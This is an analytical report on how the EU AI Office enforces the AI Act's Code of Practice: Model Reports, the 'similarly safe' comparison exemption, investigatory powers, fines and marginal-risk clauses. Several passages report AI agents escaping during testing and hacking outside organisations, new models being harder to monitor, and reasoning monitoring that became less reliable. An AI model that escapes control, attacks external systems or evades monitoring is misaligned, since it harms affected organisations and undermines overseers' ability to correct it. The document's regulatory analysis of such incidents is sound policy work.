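- OpenAI makes an exception when it "plans" to release a more capable model in less than a month. It doesn't explain what happens if it drops the plan, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.
- The exception for similarly safe models applies under the Code only if the model passes for every identified risk. OpenAI cites Appendix 2.2 but doesn't repeat that condition.

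These may be simplifications, since the document is a summary and OpenAI's full Framework could be stricter. But if OpenAI applied the public wording literally, it could skip updates that the Code requires. For example, a model that had become more willing to attack outside systems, but no better at it, would count as unchanged under OpenAI's first exception.

OpenAI would find it difficult to use the third exception for every risk, because harmful manipulation would be an obstacle. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory, has no settled risk tiers for it, and believes that monitoring after release may address it better than testing before release. Appendix 2.2 requires benchmark scores for each comparison, so without a suitable test of manipulation, OpenAI would have trouble showing that a new model is similarly safe on that risk.

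OpenAI also writes that it "may" ask external experts for help, including independent evaluators, although the Code requires external evaluation by default. Here too, a company could follow the Code in practice while describing its duty too loosely in public.

Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code. It uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and tested Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 under it. When Anthropic introduced the framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control among the risks it covers, but not harmful manipulation, which the Code requires every Signatory to assess. Anthropic's later tests of influence campaigns cover part of that risk. It could also have a fuller, unpublished Framework for the AI Office.

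Of the three, only Anthropic has public pages called "Model Report". Anthropic (2026) updated this section of its Transparency Hub on 2 October to include Claude Sonnet 5.5. It describes the pages as accessible highlights of its technical assessments and links to the full system card. The Code uses the same name, but this doesn't establish that the pages are the summaries meant in the Code, which would have to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

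Because Model Reports are confidential, public documents can't show how often companies use the exemption. A company may publish new test results and still skip external evaluation for one risk, or it may openly rely on an earlier model, as Google did, without claiming any exemption. If Gemini 3.8 Flash came from the same pre-training run as 3.7 Flash, Google could have reused the results that were still appropriate while also having external evaluators test the new version.

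## What the AI Office can check and what it has said

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand a company's safety documents and test its models, and the Commission has been able to fine the company. By early December, the AI Office had publicly used only the first of these powers, sending questions in August and November. Neither it nor the Commission had announced a formal investigation, a model evaluation or a fine. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published any guidance on the comparison rule or on the deadlines for Model Reports.

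### Four powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and answer questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can ask for more than existing documents. For example, if a company claimed that a model was similarly safe to another model, the AI Office could request the complete benchmark results for both, including runs that the company left out of its report.

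If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. The company has to give access, which may include source code. The AI Office could then rerun a comparison, although if the reference model has been retired, this depends on whether the company kept a working copy.

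Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company comply with Articles 53 and 54, but this general power doesn't mention the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. For systemic risks, the Commission can request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A Model Report with little detail is therefore a reason to ask questions and perhaps to test the model, but doesn't by itself allow the Commission to request new safeguards under that provision. Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

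Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for intentional or negligent breaches, up to a maximum of 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation.

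In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

### Breaking the Code and breaking the Act

A late Model Report breaches the Code, but Article 101 provides for fines for breaches of the Act, which sets no deadline for such a report. Suppose a Signatory tests its model thoroughly, sends an interim report at release and the full report 25 business days later, instead of 15. The Commission would find it hard to fine the company for the delay alone. But the AI Office could request the report under Article 91 and set a deadline, and the Commission could fine the company for missing it.

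An outdated report is more likely to be a sign of a breach of the Act, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a provider reassessed its model after an incident but forgot to update the report, it has mainly broken the Code. If it never reassessed the model, it may have breached Article 55 as well. Similarly, a thin report may mean that the provider did good work and described it badly, or that it did little work. The AI Office can find out which by asking for test records.

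The same distinction applies to a company that wrongly declares a model similarly safe and skips external testing. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models and try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't require outsiders to do this. The company has broken the Code, so it can no longer rely on the Code to show that its evaluation was adequate and would have to persuade the AI Office that its own tests were good enough.

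Companies that haven't signed the Code don't have to submit a Model Report, but they have the same duties under Article 55 as those that have. In its guidelines, the Commission expects them to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses other ways of complying.

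A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, could therefore choose its own reporting schedule and rule for when a minor version needs outside testing, but it would have to defend both without an agreed text to cite. Signing can also help a company that faces a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount.

### How the AI Office might learn of a problem

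A late report is easy to notice because companies announce their releases, but an outdated one is much harder to spot because the reason it needs updating may be known only inside the company.

Since August the AI Office has had an anonymous whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider. An engineer could use it to report, for example, that a company gave the reference model better tools to raise its score. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. They may notice that a model's behaviour has changed, but without seeing the Model Report they can't tell whether the change undermines it. Help Net Security points out that the complaints tool for the general public doesn't cover these duties.

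According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts for scientific support, and its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation.

Until August, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access. Article 92 gives the Commission the legal power to require access if a company refuses, but the Commission still needs staff who can test such models and a secure place to do it.

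### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August, probably on the 24th, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler gives that date, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. News reports often merge the two. Arab48, for example, reports that the Commission is reviewing replies from over 30 companies about their safety and security measures. The number of companies that received the safety questions isn't public. In Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe*, a report by the news agency dpa, Henna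 Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, says that the Commission requested information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company into thinking it may ignore them. According to Mondaq, a company may leave the Act's "simple" requests about AI systems unanswered, but the requests to model providers are legally binding.

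The question about external evaluation is the most relevant to the comparison rule. A company that had skipped external evaluation for a risk would have to say so and give its reason, so the AI Office may already know how often companies use the exemption.

In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the AI Act obliges companies to have external experts test very capable models. Her account is stricter than the text, because the duty comes from the Code, which allows exceptions. Her remark to journalists doesn't change the rule, but a company that relies on an exception should expect the AI Office to ask about it.

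### Questions about escaped agents

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

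"Investigating" probably overstates what had happened. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August. She told ECO on 9 November that the AI Office had sent specific questions about the incidents only the previous Friday. She also said that requests for information always come first and that an investigation could follow.

The November questions cover how many incidents there were, which affected the EU, and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to a Commission spokesperson cited by Uuk, the AI Office also asked about changes to the companies' risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

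These last questions nearly amount to a request for an updated Model Report. If a company replies that it revised its risk assessment because of the incidents, the AI Office can check whether it also updated the report. If the company replies that nothing changed, it will have to explain why its earlier argument still holds.

Whether the Act covers models that escape during testing is disputed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

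This helps explain why the AI Office can ask about the incidents, but it is weak grounds for concluding that an escaped prototype needs its own Model Report. That report is due when a company places a model on the market, and a company doesn't supply a model to anyone when the model breaks into someone else's servers. The official's position also makes early checks less likely. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but it would have few occasions to do so if it doesn't apply the rules during testing.

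### The Signatory Taskforce

The Signatory Taskforce met on 30 January, 13 March, 27 March and 17 July 2026. There seems to be no public report of a fifth meeting by December.

At the July meeting, the AI Office explained how data on real use can complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data can also show that a Model Report needs an update. For example, if users of a writing assistant start using it to run other software, the company's usage data might be the first sign of the change.

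Digital Magazin presents this as a new requirement, but the Code already required monitoring, and CADE's account supports only the claim that usage data can help.

### Marginal-risk clauses

The Taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies have in their safety frameworks. These clauses let a company relax its own requirements when a competitor releases a dangerous model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other models already make possible. If criminals can already download a model that writes convincing phishing emails, another model with the same ability may add little risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contained such a clause, with conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change.

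According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office says companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin, which dates the Commission's report of the meeting to 3 August, describes strict requirements for evidence and procedure. It says a company must document which competing model it uses as a reference, and that the AI Office can reject the evidence. CADE's accounts don't include these details, which may be the magazine's interpretation.

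Marginal-risk clauses are easy to confuse with the similarly safe rule because both involve a comparison with another model:

| | Similarly safe rule | Marginal-risk clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it appears | Appendix 2 of the Code | The company's own Framework |
| What the new model is compared with | A model whose risks the company has good reason to consider acceptable | Competitors' models, which may be unsafe |
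| What the company argues | The new model is no riskier than a safe one | The new model adds little to a risk that already exists |
| What the company gains | Fewer checks and less reporting | Permission to accept a risk that it would otherwise reject |

A competitor's dangerous model therefore can't serve as a reference under Appendix 2, and the rule on similarly safe models doesn't loosen the company's own risk limits.

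The best argument for marginal-risk clauses is that restraint by one company may achieve little if attackers can use another model. The company would lose customers, possibly to a less careful competitor, without making anyone safer. This argument is strongest when the other model is freely downloadable and gives attackers the same help.

This justification becomes weaker when several companies use it. If four companies each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack, each can call its own share small, but together they add about two points. The level of risk that counts as normal then rises with every release, much as it does in a chain of comparisons, and no single company controls it. A competitor can also withdraw or repair its model after others have relaxed their safeguards, which removes their justification. Limiting the clauses to exceptional cases is sensible,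 but without published criteria a company can't know which cases the AI Office would accept.

### Guidance and plans to revise the Code

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, is the most detailed official work on one of the safety Commitments from the second half of that year. It examines a different part of the chapter, Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It covers four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and ends with implementation priorities and a checklist. Nothing indicates that it belongs to a series or that a similar study of Model Reports will follow.

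The study interprets the Code by its wording, context and purpose, and also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. This method would suit Appendix 2 well. Applied to chains of comparison, *effet utile* would strengthen the case for the strict reading, under which an exempt model can't become the next reference model.

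Arab48 reports that Virkkunen mentioned advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to spend on it. Such advice could settle whether 20 business days is enough to evaluate a model that works on its own for days at a time, but no published version seems to exist.

There was also no announced date for revising the Code. In their statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting called for a review about every two years, emergency updates and continuing guidance. A review two years after publication would fall in July 2027. The Code may become less important once European standards take effect, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes it as a way to show compliance until then.

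The AI Office could settle most of the open questions without waiting for the Code to be revised. Signatories have already agreed to interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance, so it could explain in a page or two whether an exempt model may serve as a reference and when the 15-day delay begins for an update. Early guidance could turn out to be wrong as models change, but companies are already making these decisions without guidance.

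### Standard reports on biological risk

GovAI published nine recommendations on biological risk in October 2026. It argues that developers use such different methods, baselines and formats that the AI Office can't easily compare their results. One priority is a standard format for reporting "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Others include testing safeguards, stating in advance what a company will do when a model reaches a given level of ability, and assessing model versions that only trusted customers can use.

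A standard format would help the AI Office check comparisons between a reference model and its successor. If both reports gave uplift in the same form, the AI Office could see whether uplift had risen without reconstructing each company's method. Assessing trusted-customer versions separately would also help when comparing a pair like Mythos and Fable.

The drawbacks depend on how much the format prescribes. Uplift studies require people to do tasks with and without the model, which takes far longer than running a set of multiple-choice questions. A fixed format can also go out of date, or encourage companies to improve the reported number more than the underlying safety. Requiring a standard description of each test, but letting companies choose the tests, would avoid much of this. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance or a revised Code, and none would settle how to measure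 loss of control or manipulation.

### A public list of safety choices

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that many apparently technical decisions in safety reports are value judgements. For example, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which reflects a preference for overestimating a model's abilities over missing a dangerous one. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra after finding that monitoring its reasoning had become less reliable, and more testing alone can't settle whether that was acceptable.

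She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list, or taxonomy, of the points in a model's life when developers make such choices. Companies would explain what they decided at each point and why. The AI Office wouldn't tell them what to decide, but it could see which companies regularly differ from the rest and ask them to justify the differences.

The list for the comparison rule could be short. A company would state why it chose the reference model and benchmarks, how large an increase it considered negligible, and whether it decided this before seeing the scores. It should already know all of this, so stating it would add little work.

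One objection is that the Code already requires companies to justify such comparisons. Martino Lena answers that a general duty to justify lets companies decide which choices are worth mentioning. That criticism is fair, although companies can also fill a list with standard phrases. A list would make poor choices easier to challenge, but the AI Office would still have to challenge them.

### Evaluators inside companies

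Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to a similar arrangement with third-party evaluators. Evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it, whereas an EU team would answer to a public authority.

Either arrangement would deal with the timing problem better than a shorter deadline for reports. Observers would get the results during testing instead of waiting until three weeks after release, and they could see whether a company tests a reference model and its successor under the same conditions. They might also notice problems with models the company uses only in-house.

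Stationing inspectors permanently inside AI companies would be difficult. Each team would need people with rare skills, whom the AI Office also needs to read reports and run its own evaluations. Every outsider with access to an unreleased model adds a security risk. Inspectors who spend months among developers may come to share their assumptions, and a company could later cite their presence as a sign of approval. Articles 91 and 92 provide for requests and evaluations, not permanent offices inside a company, so the EU would probably need the companies' consent or a new law. Most of these companies are also based outside the EU.

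Checking a small number of claims would take fewer resources. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups suggest verifying claims about computing power and evaluation results. The AI Office could start by repeating a few of the comparisons that companies use to skip external testing. Even a few repeats a year would give companies a reason to be careful with every comparison. But Article 92 doesn't clearly allow random checks, because the AI Office can use it only when it has insufficient information or is investigating a systemic risk. If a company didn't agree to a check, the AI Office would first have to ask for the test records and show what was missing from them.
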